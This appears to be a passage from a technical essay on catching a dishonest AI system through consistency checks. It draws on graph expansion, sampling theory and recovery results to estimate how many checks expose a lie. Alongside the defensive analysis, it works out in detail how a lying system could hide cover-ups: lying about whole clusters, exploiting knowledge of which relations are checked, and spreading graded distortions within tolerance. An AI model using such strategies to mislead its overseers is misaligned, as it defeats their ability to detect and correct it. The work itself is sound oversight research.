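The contagion argument works better against a liar who answers one question at a time, like the traveller in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Such a liar may try to stay consistent with earlier answers but not consider later questions, and so answer every new question that bears on an earlier lie with another lie. In the random layout, over 1,100 relations lead out of 100 lies, so the questioner does not run out of follow-up questions. A system that knows the relations in advance can predict this spread and accept the first 20 contradictions instead of telling more lies.

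### A lone lie on the ring

Exposing a lone lie does not require expansion. The ring has very little expansion, but telling more lies to cover up the first doesn't reduce the number of inconsistencies there either.

If a lie and a verified answer are more than ten places apart, ten chains of relations connect them clockwise. Each chain goes from the lie to a different one of the next ten questions, then moves ahead ten places at a time until it is within ten places of the verified answer, and then goes to that answer. Because the chains begin with different questions and move ahead by the same distance, no two share a question between the lie and the verified answer. Ten more chains run anticlockwise in the same way. These 20 chains share no relation, so by the result on chains in the previous section, every cover-up leaves at least 20 contradictions, and the lie alone leaves exactly 20.

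The ring gives much less protection against lies about many questions. If each question concerns one minute of a machine's activity, 10,000 questions cover about a week, and a false account of one whole day requires 1,440 consecutive lies. These leave 110 contradictions on the ring, whereas any 1,440 lies in the random layout leave at least 13,900. The 110 contradictions cluster around the midnights that begin and end the day. An overseer might notice that the account is inconsistent there, but would still need a verified answer to know which side of midnight is false.

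### Expansion relative to verified answers

Ordinary expansion takes no account of which answers the overseer can verify. A more direct measure is the smallest number of outgoing links per question over all sets that contain no verified answer, however large:

Ψ = the smallest value of cut(S) / |S| over non-empty sets S that avoid every verified answer.

*Label Selection on Graphs* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2009) introduced this quantity for the machine learning problem of predicting a yes-or-no label for every point of a graph from the labels of a chosen few, given that linked points usually have the same label. A follow-up paper, *Active Semi-Supervised Learning using Submodular Functions* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2012), explained Ψ by imagining an adversary who tries to separate points from the labelled ones. If Ψ is small, the adversary can separate many points by cutting few links. A liar who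 has to avoid verified answers faces the same problem.

Their main theorem limits the number of wrong predictions. The wrongly labelled points form a set with no labelled point in it, so the set has at least Ψ outgoing links per mistake. On each of those links, the predicted labels match where the true ones differ, or the reverse. In a question graph, the same reasoning gives

number of lies ≤ number of contradictions / Ψ.

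If the engineer has verified the backup folder and the invoice, four of the six questions remain. The set of all four has the lowest ratio of outgoing relations to questions, two to four, so Ψ is 0.5. An engineer who finds two contradictions can conclude that there are at most four lies, and lying about all four questions leaves exactly two contradictions. If the engineer also verifies that the machine was off, the set of all three remaining questions has the lowest ratio. Lying about all three leaves five contradictions, so Ψ rises to 5/3.

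A second version of the theorem allows for wrong relations. Suppose b of the overseer's relations are wrong, meaning that the true answers break them. The overseer chooses the answers that break the fewest relations while agreeing with the verified answers. These chosen answers also break at most b relations, so they disagree with the true answers on at most 2b relations, and at most 2b/Ψ of them are wrong.

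The recovery theorems in the previous section assumed that wrong relations fall at random. This bound holds even if an adversary places them, but it is weak as a result. With 10,000 questions, 5,000 wrong relations and a Ψ of 0.2, it limits the number of wrong answers to 50,000, which is more than the number of questions.

Ψ depends heavily on where the verified answers are. The table gives Ψ for the running example when the overseer can verify 100 answers, assuming that the clusters are well connected internally.

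| Layout | Verified answers | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any 100 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Ring | Every hundredth question | 0.20 |
| Ring | 100 in a row | 0.011 |
| Clusters | One in each cluster | 0.20 |
| Clusters | All in one cluster | 0.0004 |

No choice of 100 verified answers can raise Ψ above about 0.20, because those answers together have only 2,000 relations and the system can lie about all 9,900 other questions. The figure of 0.11 for the random layout comes from the cut bound with |S| = 9,900. If the overseer verifies only one complete cluster, the system can invert the answers in the other 99 clusters and leave only four contradictions. If the verified answers are well placed, the ring and the clusters do as well on this measure as the random layout.

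*Active Learning on Trees and Graphs* (2013) illustrates the same effect with two star-shaped graphs. All the points in a star share one label, which is chosen at random for each star. A learner who may ask for two labels can work out all the others by asking about one point in each star. If the stars are equally large and the learner picks two points at random, both fall in the same star about half the time, and the learner then has to guess the other star's label.

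Because Ψ describes the worst set of any size, it can be a poor guide to small sets of lies. In the random layout with 100 verified answers and 20 contradictions, the bound based on Ψ allows up to 177 lies, but the cut bound allows at most one.

Combining Ψ with the earlier count gives a guarantee about lone lies. When every question has 20 relations, a cover-up with fewer than 21 lies always leaves at least 20 contradictions. If Ψ is at least 20/21, a larger cover-up does too. Then, for every unverified question in any layout, no cover-up leaves fewer contradictions than the lone lie.

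Guillory and Bilmes point to a simple way of reaching that level, which is to verify enough answers that every unverified question has a relation with at least one of them. Ψ is then at least 1. In the running example this takes at least 477 verified answers, since each one covers its own question and 20 others. That is often more than the overseer needs. On the ring, for example, one verified answer is enough.

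### Computing the two kinds of expansion

Guillory and Bilmes's procedure computes Ψ efficiently. It starts with the set of all unverified questions and computes r, the set's ratio of outgoing links to questions. It then finds the set S that minimizes cut(S) − r|S|. If the minimum is negative, S has a lower ratio, and the procedure repeats the search with that ratio as r. If the minimum is zero, r is Ψ. Each search is a minimum-cut problem, and the procedure needs at most n of them.

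No comparably fast method is known for computing ordinary expansion. *On the Expansion of Graphs of 0/1-Polytopes* proves that this is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every graph would also give fast solutions to many problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Gupte, Siebenhofer and Wiegele (*Edge expansion of a graph*, 2024) can routinely compute h exactly for graphs of up to 400 points, but the running example has 25 times as many.

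The two definitions differ only in that Ψ divides by the size of S, while h divides by the size of S or its complement, whichever is smaller. A minimum-cut program can subtract a fixed amount for each question in S, but it has no similar way to keep S below half the graph. For a large graph, an overseer would settle for the spectral bound, since standard software finds λ quickly.

Choosing which answers to verify is also hard. John, Meierhans and Probst Gutenberg (2026), in *An Approximation Algorithm for Graph Label Selection*, note that finding the k points that make Ψ largest is NP-hard, and that choosing them one at a time can give a very poor result. Suppose the overseer can verify all but one answer in the example of the hub with 9,999 outer questions. Leaving out the hub makes Ψ 9,999. If the overseer starts by verifying the hub, which looks like the obvious first choice, the question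 left over has only one relation and Ψ is 1.

Their algorithm first replaces the graph with a tree that has nearly the same cuts, then solves the problem exactly on the tree. The result is within a factor of roughly (log n)^1.5 of the best possible. A faster version without that guarantee chose 100 points from a network of co-authors in 22 seconds, while an earlier algorithm that finds sets of similar quality took more than six hours. The team warns that its timings are rough.

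A large Ψ doesn't always mean good predictions. Guillory and Bilmes tried to increase it by repeatedly labelling a random point from the current worst set. On the Digit1 benchmark, with ten labels, this method mislabelled half the points, compared with 21% for a standard method that labels random points. The worst set usually contained almost every unlabelled point, so choosing from it was little better than choosing at random. They reduced the error to 5% by splitting the graph into ten clusters and labelling one point in each. The links in that test recorded only that two images looked alike, so linked images could have different labels without anything being false.

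## How many relations must exist, and how many must be checked

Connecting n questions takes at least n − 1 relations, and a connected graph with exactly that many is a *tree*. If one answer in a tree is verified, every lie breaks at least one relation, but a very large lie may break only one. Removing any relation splits the tree in two, and the system can lie about every question in the part without the verified answer while breaking only that relation. If 10,000 questions form a single chain with the verified answer at one end, lying about the far half leaves one contradiction, in the middle of the chain. Every tree of 10,000 questions has 9,999 lie sets of this kind, one for each relation.

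Adding a relation to a tree closes a cycle, and a cycle never contains exactly one contradiction. Each contradiction marks a switch between honest answers and lies, and going around the cycle leads back to the first answer, so the number of switches is even. The new relation therefore removes one of the lie sets that leave only one contradiction for each tree relation on the path between the two questions it joins. It removes two if the questions are two steps apart, and all 9,999 if they are the ends of the chain. The closed chain still has almost 50 million lie sets that leave two contradictions, one for each pair of relations.

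An overseer who wants every lie set to leave at least c contradictions must give each unverified question at least c relations, because a single lie can break only the relations involving that question. Each relation links two questions, so n questions need roughly nc/2 relations. That number is enough in the ring and random layouts, where 100,000 relations and one verified answer guarantee at least 20 contradictions for every lie set. The clustered layout, with the same number of relations, guarantees only four.

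Abbe and colleagues describe the same structure as a simple error-correcting code, in which the hidden labels are the message and the links encode it. Codes protect a message by sending more than the minimum. In the running example, the 9,999 relations of a spanning tree determine every answer once one answer is verified, and the other 90,001 relations are redundant.

### Checking a fixed share of the relations

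Suppose the overseer checks each relation independently with probability p, the checking rate. A lie set that leaves c contradictions escapes only if the overseer checks none of them, which has probability (1 − p)^c. So

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^c.

At a checking rate of 5%, the overseer catches a lone lie with 20 contradictions 64% of the time. If the system lies about a whole cluster and leaves four contradictions, the overseer catches it 18.5% of the time. If the system lies about half of a chain, it leaves one contradiction, and the chance of catching it is 5%.

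A system that cannot tell which relations the overseer will check does best by leaving as few contradictions as possible, so the overseer can count only on the detection rate for the cover-up that leaves the fewest. At p = 5%, catching every lie at least 95% of the time would take 59 contradictions per lie set, and therefore at least 295,000 relations. With 20 contradictions per lie set, the overseer could reach 95% by raising p to 14%, and with four, p would have to be 53%.

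### A fixed rate or a fixed budget

Adding relations makes a lone lie easier to catch only if the overseer also makes more checks. If each question had 200 relations instead of 20, a lone lie would escape a 5% check only about once in 28,500 attempts, but the overseer would have to make 50,000 checks instead of 5,000. If the budget stays at 5,000, the checking rate falls to 0.5%, and the overseer catches a lone lie 63% of the time, slightly less often than with 20 relations per question.

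The number of random checks needed to catch a lone lie barely depends on how many relations each question has. If n questions have d relations each, a lone lie breaks d of the nd/2 relations, which is a share of 2/n whatever d is. An overseer who makes B random checks finds 2B/n broken relations on average and misses the lie with a probability of about e^(−2B/n). With 10,000 questions, catching the lie 95% of the time takes about 15,000 checks, whether each question has 20 relations or 2,000. Very sparse graphs do slightly better. In a closed chain of 10,000 questions, a lone lie breaks two relations, so checking 5,000 relations, half of the total, catches it 75% of the time.

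The table compares a 5% checking rate with a budget of 100 random checks.

| Lie set | Contradictions | Caught at a 5% rate | Caught by 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 20 | 64% | 2% |
| A whole cluster | 4 | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| Block of 5,000 on the ring | 110 | 99.6% | 10% |
| Any 5,000 in the random layout | at least 28,200 | almost always | almost always |

With a fixed number of checks, the chance of catching a lie set depends on the share of all relations it breaks. In the random layout, 5,000 lies break at least 28% of relations, so the chance that 100 checks all miss the lies is less than one in 100 trillion. In that layout, 100 checks also catch any set of between about 270 and 9,730 lies at least 95% of the time. On the ring, no single block of lies of any length has a 95% chance of being caught with 100 checks. Adding relations per question helps a little against large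 lie sets. With 200 relations per question, 5,000 lies in a random layout would break at least 43% of all relations.

Verifying 100 random answers directly, where that is possible, finds a lone lie 1% of the time. This is half as often as 100 relation checks do, because each relation check involves two questions. When the lies are a block of 5,000 on the ring, direct verification almost always succeeds, while relation checks succeed one time in ten. Nearly all of the false answers in the block agree with each other, so comparing them reveals nothing.

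### Aiming the checks

Random checks work well for finding widespread lies in a well-connected graph, but poorly for finding a single lie. An overseer who knows which question matters can do much better. In the random layout, a chain of four or fewer relations connects almost any question to a verified answer. Checking the whole chain is certain to expose a lie, so four targeted checks are more effective than 15,000 random ones.

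If no verified answer is within reach, the overseer can check the question's own 20 relations. A lone lie breaks all of them, so checking any one exposes it. To pass all 20 checks, the system must also lie about all 20 neighbours. In the random layout, those 21 lies typically break the 380 relations that lead further out, so checking any one of those reveals a contradiction.

An overseer who doesn't know which of the 10,000 questions matters still does better by arranging the checks than by drawing each one independently. Independent draws at a 5% rate give some questions three or four checks and others none. If the overseer instead pairs up the questions, so that each belongs to exactly one checked relation, this also takes 5,000 checks but catches every lone lie, because a lone lie breaks every relation its question belongs to.

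The overseer can choose the pairing at random so that every relation has a 5% chance of being checked. A theorem by Jack Edmonds guarantees that this is possible when the number of questions is even and every set with an odd number of questions has at least d relations leading out of it, as in the ring and the random layout. The system's best response is then to lie about two linked questions. The lies go undetected only if the pairing joins those two questions, which has a 5% chance of happening.

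However, pairing can also make a lie harder to catch. Suppose the overseer could pair the questions in the clustered layout in the same way. In a cluster of 100 questions, those without a partner outside the cluster must pair up with each other, so the number with outside partners is always even. The overseer therefore never checks exactly one of the cluster's four outgoing relations. It checks 0.2 of them on average, so it catches a cluster-wide lie at most 10% of the time. Independent checks at the same rate catch it 18.5% of the time.

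### If the system can predict the checks

These percentages hold only if the system has no information about which relations the overseer will check. If it has this information, contradictions on the other relations carry no penalty, and the system can look for a lie with a low penalty in the much sparser graph of checked relations.

At a 5% rate in the random layout, each question has one checked relation on average. Checked relations link a verified answer to an average of one question directly, 0.95 more at the next step, then 0.95² and so on, for a total of about 20. A system with access to the list of checked relations can therefore lie about almost any of the other 9,979 questions, along with the few that checked relations connect to it, and pass every check. If the list were secret, the same 5,000 checks would catch a lone lie 64% of the time.

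There are several ways a system might learn which relations are in the sample. If the overseer asks a question only when about to compare its answer with another, the system can infer the checks from the questions. If the overseer penalises contradictions on the same relations throughout training, the training rewards consistency only on those relations. The simplest remedy is to collect all the answers before drawing the sample. That doesn't work when someone has to act on the answers as they arrive, or when some relations are so much easier to check that the system can guess which ones the overseer will favour.

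An overseer who cannot keep the sample secret must check at least one relation of every question. Choosing relations at random is an inefficient way to do this. At p = 5%, the chance that none of a question's 20 relations is checked is 0.95^20, or 36%, so about 3,600 of the 10,000 questions have no checked relation. The expected number of such questions falls to one only when p reaches about 37%, and even then there will more likely than not be at least one. For a 99% chance of covering every question, the overseer must check about half of all relations.

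The reason is that random checks often fall on questions that already have one. When p is small, a question with d relations goes unchecked with probability about e^(−pd), so the expected number of unchecked questions is n × e^(−pd). This number falls to one when pd = ln(n) checks are made per question, which is 9.2 for 10,000 questions, or about 46,000 checks in all. The number of checks needed per question grows slowly, rising by about 0.7 each time the number of questions doubles.

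In the random layout, the number of questions the system can lie about freely falls quickly as p rises. At p = 10%, checked relations join about 81% of the questions into one large piece. If the verified answer is in that piece, a system that knows the sample can lie freely only about the other 19%. At p = 20%, it can lie freely about only around 125 questions, nearly all of which have no checked relation. At 37%, pairs of questions linked only to each other are also practically gone, and the only likely gap is a single question with no checked relation. The clustered layout is worse, because at 37% all four relations leading out of a cluster still go unchecked about 16% of the time.

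### Karger's theorem

A general guarantee against a system that knows the sample has to cover every possible lie set at once. There are about 2^n of these, so it might seem that some would always slip through. Karger (1999), in *Random Sampling in Cut, Flow, and Network Design Problems*, proved that none does if the graph's smallest cut is large enough. If that cut has c links and each link enters the sample with probability

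p = 3(k + 2) ln(n) / (t²c),

then every cut in the graph has between 1 − t and 1 + t times its expected number of sampled links. The probability of failure is of order 1/n^k, and t can be at most 1.

Fewer than n^(2α) cuts have at most α times as many links as the smallest one, so the number of such cuts grows at most exponentially with α. The chance that a random sample badly misrepresents a cut shrinks exponentially with the cut's size. When c is large enough, this chance shrinks faster than the number of cuts grows, so the total chance of failure over all cuts is very small. For lies, this means that only a limited number of lie sets leave few contradictions, and random checks are very unlikely to miss the rest.

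Karger wanted faster algorithms for finding minimum cuts, which are easier to compute in a small sample of a graph. The theorem ensures that a minimum cut in the sample is close to minimum in the full graph. An overseer could use the same method to look for cover-ups that violate few relations in a very large question graph, if the graph's smallest cut were big enough.

The threshold that Guruswami and colleagues relied on, 12 ln(n) links divided by the checking rate, is the case k = 2 with t close to 1. At a 5% rate, each of 10,000 questions would need about 2,200 relations. This is far more than the coverage calculation gives for the random layout, partly because the theorem must hold for every graph with the same minimum cut. The theorem also applies only to undirected graphs, so it gives no guarantee for one-way implications. Karger notes that cuts in directed graphs do not seem to behave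 as predictably under sampling.

An overseer who worries only about large lies can check fewer relations. *Minimum-weight Spanning Tree Construction in O(log log log n) Rounds on the Congested Clique* (2014), a paper on networks of computers that exchange short messages, requires a sample with at least one link from every large cut, meaning one whose size is proportional to n. The sample may miss small cuts, just as the overseer may leave lone lies unchecked.

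The other way to improve on Karger's theorem is to check different relations at different rates. A system may know these rates even if it doesn't know which relations are in the sample. Its chance of escaping detection is the product of (1 − p) over the contradictions it leaves, where p is the rate at which each one is checked. The set of lies that maximises this product is again a minimum cut, with each link weighted by −ln(1 − p). The overseer should therefore raise the rate where few links connect one part of the graph to the rest.

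In *Randomized Approximation Schemes for Cuts and Flows in Capacitated Graphs*, Benczúr and Karger sample each link at a rate inversely proportional to how tightly connected its surroundings are, and give the sampled links extra weight to make up for those left out. About n log n links are then enough to approximate every cut, however small the smallest one is.

In the clustered layout, only 200 relations run between clusters, so an overseer with 5,000 checks can check all 200 and spread the other 4,800 at random inside the clusters. Compared with uniform checking, this lowers the chance of catching a lone lie with no relations outside its cluster from 64% to 63%, but raises the chance of catching a lie about a whole cluster from 18.5% to 100%.

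### When the overseer makes mistakes

A single failed check proves that something is false only if the overseer judges relations correctly. If the overseer misjudges 5% of them, 5,000 random checks produce about 250 false alarms, and a lone lie adds about one real contradiction, which is too few for the overseer to notice. As before, the overseer can fix this by running enough checks on each question for the correct judgments to outnumber the wrong ones.

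The theorems about this concern *exact recovery*, which means working out every label correctly, up to a flip of all of them, from reports that are wrong at random with probability ε. The earlier formula from Abbe and colleagues applies when ε is close to one half. *Achieving Exact Cluster Recovery Threshold via Semidefinite Programming: Extensions* (2015) found the threshold for any fixed error rate. In a large random graph, recovery becomes possible when the average number of reports per point exceeds

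ln(n) / (√(1 − ε) − √ε)².

The formula reflects the risk that a question's wrong reports match or outnumber its correct ones. With an average of a·ln(n) random checks per question, this happens to a given question with probability about 1/n^x, where x = a(√(1 − ε) − √ε)². It will happen to at least one of the n questions unless x is greater than 1.

The middle column of the table applies the formula to 10,000 questions. Abbe and colleagues also considered a checker that returns no verdict where it would have made a mistake. The graph then only has to stay connected after the overseer discards the checks without a verdict, which takes ln(n)/(1 − ε) checks per question (last column).

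| Share of checks that fail | Checks per question if failures are wrong verdicts | Checks per question if failures are missing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| 5% | 16.3 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 23 | 10.2 |
| 20% | 46 | 11.5 |
| 40% | 456 | 15.4 |

These thresholds are exact only in the limit of very large graphs. An overseer whose checker fails 40% of the time needs about 30 times as many checks when the failures look like verdicts as when the checker declines to judge. Letting a checker decline when it is unsure is therefore worthwhile, as long as it is unsure about the relations it would get wrong.

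Spreading the checks evenly also reduces the number needed. In the table, the number of checks varies randomly from question to question, and the questions with the fewest are the most likely to go wrong. If every question gets exactly 11 checks and 5% of verdicts are wrong, the chance that a given question has six or more wrong verdicts is about one in 170,000. That is an average of 0.06 failures across 10,000 questions, so 11 evenly spread checks per question work roughly as well as an average of 16 spread at random.

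With a constant average number of checks per question, exact recovery of a large random graph is impossible because some fraction of the questions gets no checks. The overseer can then only hope to do better than chance, which, according to *Achieving Exact Cluster Recovery Threshold via Semidefinite Programming: Extensions*, requires an average of more than 1/(1 − 2ε)² checks per question. For an error rate ε of 5%, that is 1.23. The 5% checking rate gives an average of one, which is too few even for an overseer who makes no mistakes.

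### Does the layout matter when relations are unreliable?

Chen, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Community Recovery in Graphs with Locality*, found that an error-prone overseer needs the same number of checks on a ring as on a graph in which any two points can be compared, even though large lies contradict far fewer relations on the ring than in the random layout. Their motivating problem came from genetics, where DNA readings compare variants at most about 100 places apart on a chromosome with some 100,000 of them.

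In both cases, the hardest error to rule out is again a single point whose reports are mostly wrong. Ruling this out for every point takes a number of reports that grows like n ln(n). A mistake about a long block of the ring is much less likely, because it requires wrong reports on half the links at both ends of the block. In a question graph, a lone lie therefore takes the most checking to detect.

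One of the algorithms that Chen and colleagues propose first estimates the labels in a small, fully connected part of the graph, then moves outward and labels each new point by majority vote. These two stages need only a constant number of reports per point and get nearly every label right. The last stage corrects the few remaining errors and requires the extra factor of ln(n). The theorem requires each point to be linked to at least on the order of (ln n)³ neighbours on either side. That is about 780 for 10,000 questions, so the theorem does not strictly cover the ring in the running example, where each question reaches ten places.

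*Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* reached a similar conclusion, up to constant factors, for a broad class of evenly built graphs that includes rings, grids and many expanders. Earlier guarantees relied on expansion. Abbe and colleagues proved that recovery works on any graph whose degree is high enough relative to its expansion, but on a ring their condition would require more relations per question than there are questions.

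They also saw that expansion alone does not determine whether recovery works. Their example was a graph with two well-connected halves joined by only ln(n) links. Its expansion tends to zero as the graph grows, yet recovery still works, because it is very unlikely that half of those links are wrong. They left open which property of a graph does determine whether recovery works.

Even when every question has many relations, a small group of questions may have only one or two links to the rest, so one wrong report can flip the whole group. For any fixed degree, Foster and colleagues describe graphs with such groups, in which no method can get the number of wrong labels below the order of εn, even with weak direct evidence about each point. On a ring of degree d, the number can be as low as the order of n × ε^(d/2). For 10,000 questions with 20 relations each and 5% errors, leaving out constants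 and logarithms, the first formula gives 500 wrong answers and the second gives practically none.

Finding the labels that fit the most reports is NP-hard in general, but fast methods can recover the labels from the minimum number of reports. In Abbe and colleagues' analysis, one such method needed up to twice that minimum. *Achieving Exact Cluster Recovery Threshold via Semidefinite Programming: Extensions* showed that the same method works down to the minimum, and *Spectral Recovery of Binary Censored Block Models* (2021) reached it with a simpler method based on eigenvectors.

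An overseer can test one question's answer without recovering the other 9,999. In the random layout, about 20 chains of roughly five relations each connect that question to a verified answer, and the chains share no relations. Each chain contains an odd number of contradictions if the question's answer is a lie, and an even number otherwise. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, the overseer misjudges whether the number is odd or even on about 20% of chains, so a single chain is weak evidence. But the chance of misjudging ten or more of the 20 is only about 0.3%. This takes 100 checks. When the overseer placed 100 checks at random and made no mistakes, the overseer found a lone lie 2% of the time.

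## One-way, graded and many-question relations

The counts so far assume that each relation joins two yes-or-no questions and that either answer fixes the other. Many real relations are looser, and a lie spreads through them differently. Passing a test implies running it, but not the reverse. Two estimates of the same risk should be close but need not be equal. A budget total depends on a dozen figures.

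### Implications

The relation "if A then B" rules out only one pair of answers, yes to A and no to B. The honest answers satisfy it, so they are one of the three remaining pairs. The table shows what happens to the relation when the system lies.

| Honest answers to A and B | Lie about A only | Lie about B only | Lie about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | holds | breaks | holds |
| No, no | breaks | holds | holds |
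| No, yes | holds | holds | breaks |

A two-way relation breaks whenever the system lies about exactly one of its questions. An implication allows three combinations of true answers, so there are six ways to lie about exactly one of its questions, and only two of them break it. It can also break when the system lies about both. The number of contradictions is therefore the number of implications that lead from a question answered yes to a question answered no, rather than the size of the cut around the lie set.

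Suppose B is true and the system denies it. To stay consistent, the system must also deny every truth that implies B, directly or through a chain of implications, but it can still affirm whatever B implies. If the system instead asserts a falsehood A, it must also assert everything that A implies, directly or through a chain, but it can still deny whatever implies A.

This makes a lone lie harder to catch. Suppose a true answer in the running example has 20 implications, ten leading to it and ten leading from it, and that half of the ten statements that imply it are true. Denying the answer then breaks five relations. At a checking rate of 5%, the overseer catches the lie 23% of the time, compared with 64% when all 20 relations are two-way.

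### A trip to Leeds

An employee lives in London, and her company held a meeting at its Leeds office on Tuesday. Her manager asks five questions:

- M: Did you attend the meeting?
- S: Is your name on the sign-in sheet?
- L: Were you in Leeds on Tuesday?
- R: Did you buy lunch at Leeds station?
- H: Did you leave home on Tuesday?

Four implications connect the questions. Everyone who attended signed in (M→S) and was in Leeds (M→L). Anyone who bought lunch at the station was also in Leeds (R→L), and anyone in Leeds had left their home in London (L→H). The manager can verify the answers to S, R and H by checking the sign-in sheet, the lunch on the company card and the camera at the employee's front door.

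Suppose she stayed at home but claims she attended the meeting. The honest answer to all five questions is no, so this one lie breaks M→S and M→L. If she also says she was in Leeds, she repairs M→L but breaks L→H, so at least two contradictions remain. Saying she didn't buy lunch at the station doesn't contradict her claim, because people can attend a meeting without buying lunch there.

Now suppose she attended, bought lunch at the station, and denies having been in Leeds. All five honest answers are yes. Denying L breaks M→L and R→L, and she can repair the first by also denying that she attended. Her name on the sheet doesn't contradict this, since a colleague could have written it. The only remaining contradiction is between buying lunch at the station and denying having been in Leeds. If all four relations had been two-way, at least three contradictions would have remained.

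If she admits everything except attending the meeting, her answers contain no contradictions. None of the other four facts implies that she attended, so the manager can't disprove her denial even by verifying all four.

### The cheapest cover-up as a directed cut

Ford and Fulkerson's theorem also covers pipes that carry flow in only one direction, so it still gives the smallest number of contradictions a cover-up can leave. For a false yes, that number equals the largest number of chains of implications that lead from the lie to verified noes without sharing a relation. For a false no, the chains run from verified yeses to the lie. In the example, M→S and M→L→H are two such chains for the false claim to have attended, and R→L is the only one for the denial of having been in Leeds.

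The system never needs to deny a truth to cover up a false yes. True statements imply only true statements. If the system instead admits every truth it has denied, its answers violate no implication that starts from a truth, and they violate no more of the implications that start from its false claims than before. By the same reasoning, the system never needs to assert a falsehood to cover up a false no.

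An overseer therefore needs verified noes to catch a system claiming work it didn't do, and verified yeses to catch it concealing something. If all the verified answers are yeses, the system can answer yes to every question without violating any implication.

Other relations between two answers can be rewritten as implications. For instance, "A and B are not both true" means "if A then not B" and "if B then not A". *Monotonicity testing over general poset domains* (Fischer, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2002) uses this conversion to turn any collection of such conditions into a network of arrows, with separate points for each statement and its negation. The converted network works as well as the original for finding how many answers a tester has to read, which was the aim of the conversion.

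The minimum-cut method no longer works after the conversion, because it could choose the same answer for a statement and its negation. Suppose a security manager falsely says that no guards were on duty last night. Every corridor has a post at each end, and the rules require a guard at one or both. If the manager admits that a guard was at a post, that contradicts the first claim. If the manager denies it for both ends of a corridor, the answers contradict the rule. The fewest possible contradictions equals the fewest posts that include at least one end of every corridor. Finding that number is an NP-hard problem called vertex cover, so no fast method is likely to find the answers with the fewest contradictions for every mixture of relations.

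Widespread inconsistency, by contrast, is fairly easy to find when all the relations are implications. Fischer and colleagues proved that if at least m answers must change before every implication holds, then the questions contain m broken pairs, with no question in more than one pair. In each pair, a question answered yes implies one answered no, either directly or through a chain.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers would have to change. An overseer who asks 550 questions at random will, on average, ask both questions in about three of the 1,000 pairs, and will miss every pair only about 5% of the time. The number of questions needed grows with the square root of the total. The overseer has to compare every sampled pair that a chain of implications connects, because the questions in the middle of the chain will usually not be in the sample. Once all those pairs pass, the overseer can learn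 nothing more from the implications, because, as Fischer and colleagues showed, the unasked questions then always have answers that fit.

The test detects no lie if the false answers are all consistent with each other, as when the employee who stayed at home also claims to have left home, travelled to Leeds and signed in.

### When answers are probabilities

A system may also give probabilities instead of yes or no. When two questions are related closely enough that their probabilities should match, the overseer may still accept any gap up to a tolerance t, because even an honest system estimates imprecisely. The consistency rules that researchers have tested on forecasts, described later, are graded relations of this kind.

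A tolerance lets a liar spread a distortion across linked questions. Suppose the system reports a probability of 0.80 where it believes 0.50, a distortion D of 0.30. With a tolerance of 0.05, it can report 0.75 for the neighbouring questions, 0.70 for their neighbours, and so on back to 0.50, without breaking any relation by more than the tolerance.

If the honest answers to related questions are equal, so that they leave the whole tolerance free, this works exactly when

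D ≤ t × (number of steps to the nearest verified answer).

The proof uses the shortest chain of relations from the lie to a verified answer. Along this chain, the distortion must fall from D to zero and can change by at most t at each step, so a chain of L steps allows a distortion of at most tL. Conversely, if D is at most tL, the system can shift the false answer by D and reduce the shift by t with each step away from the lie until it reaches zero. Related questions differ by at most one step in their distance from the lie, so their shifts differ by at most t. Every verified answer is at least L steps away, so its shift is zero.

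The same reasoning shows how many answers the system has to alter. The answer to a question k steps from the lie must shift by at least D − kt, or the distortion would fall by more than t in at least one step. With D at 0.30 and t at 0.05, the system has to alter every answer within five steps. The table gives the number of these answers for four layouts. In the tree, every question has three relations and no chain leads back to the question where it started. The figures for the random layout are estimates.

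| Steps from the lie | Smallest shift | Closed chain | Square grid | Tree | Random layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 8 | 6 | about 370 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 12 | 12 | about 4,900 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2 | 16 | 24 | about 4,700 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2 | 20 | 48 | practically none left |
| Total | | 11 | 61 | 94 | practically all 10,000 |

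A graded lie fades with distance, so its extent depends on how many questions lie within a few steps. If that number grows quickly with distance, the liar must tell many compensating lies. With yes-or-no answers and two-way relations, a liar who wanted no contradictions had to lie throughout the connected component, whatever its layout. If the overseer checks 100 random graded answers directly and can tell a shift of 0.05 from honest imprecision, the chance of finding an altered one is about 10% on the closed chain, 46% on the grid and 61% on the tree, and finding one is practically certain in the random layout.

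Each verified answer also rules out more distortion in the random layout. A distortion of 0.30 can stay hidden only if every verified answer is at least six steps away, but in the random layout almost no two questions are more than four steps apart. One verified answer therefore limits the hidden distortion to about 0.20 anywhere, and to 0.15 for the half of the questions within three steps of it. On a closed chain of 10,000 questions, the overseer would need 910 verified answers, about one for every eleven questions, to rule out a distortion of 0.30 everywhere.

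Lowering the tolerance increases the number of altered answers most in layouts that branch quickly. If the overseer halves it to 0.025, the number rises from 11 to 23 on the closed chain, from 61 to 265 on the grid, and from 94 to 6,142 in a large enough tree. But an honest but imprecise system would then exceed the tolerance more often, so the overseer can't lower it indefinitely.

All of this assumes that the liar avoids every gap above the tolerance. If the overseer allows some of these gaps, the system can shift one answer by 0.30 and leave the neighbouring answers unchanged, just as the yes-or-no liar can tell a single lie and accept 20 contradictions.

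Honest answers to related questions are rarely exactly equal. A more general rule allows for this gap: an answer can pass if and only if it differs from each verified answer by at most t times the number of steps between them. Mathematicians call this the extension of a Lipschitz function, and E. J. McShane proved a broad version in 1934. Suppose t is 0.05 and the only verified answer is 0.50, four steps away. The system can then report anything from 0.30 to 0.70. If its honest answer is 0.65, it can exaggerate by only 0.05 but understate by 0.35, because the honest answer is already 0.15 above the verified one and the most it can differ is 0.20.

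### Sums and parities

A budget table lists spending by department and month, and the overseer knows the total for every row and column. If an accountant adds £1,000 to marketing's figure for March, the totals for marketing and March no longer match. Subtracting £1,000 from sales in March corrects the March total but makes the sales total wrong. If the accountant then adds £1,000 to sales in April and subtracts £1,000 from marketing in April, every total matches again. The accountant can therefore falsify four figures without contradicting any total, however large the table is.

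The trick works because each total that contains a false figure contains two of them, and their errors cancel. The same can happen with parity relations, which fix whether the number of yes answers in a group is odd or even. One lie in the group breaks the relation and any second lie restores it, whereas with sums the liar has to choose the amounts so that the errors cancel.

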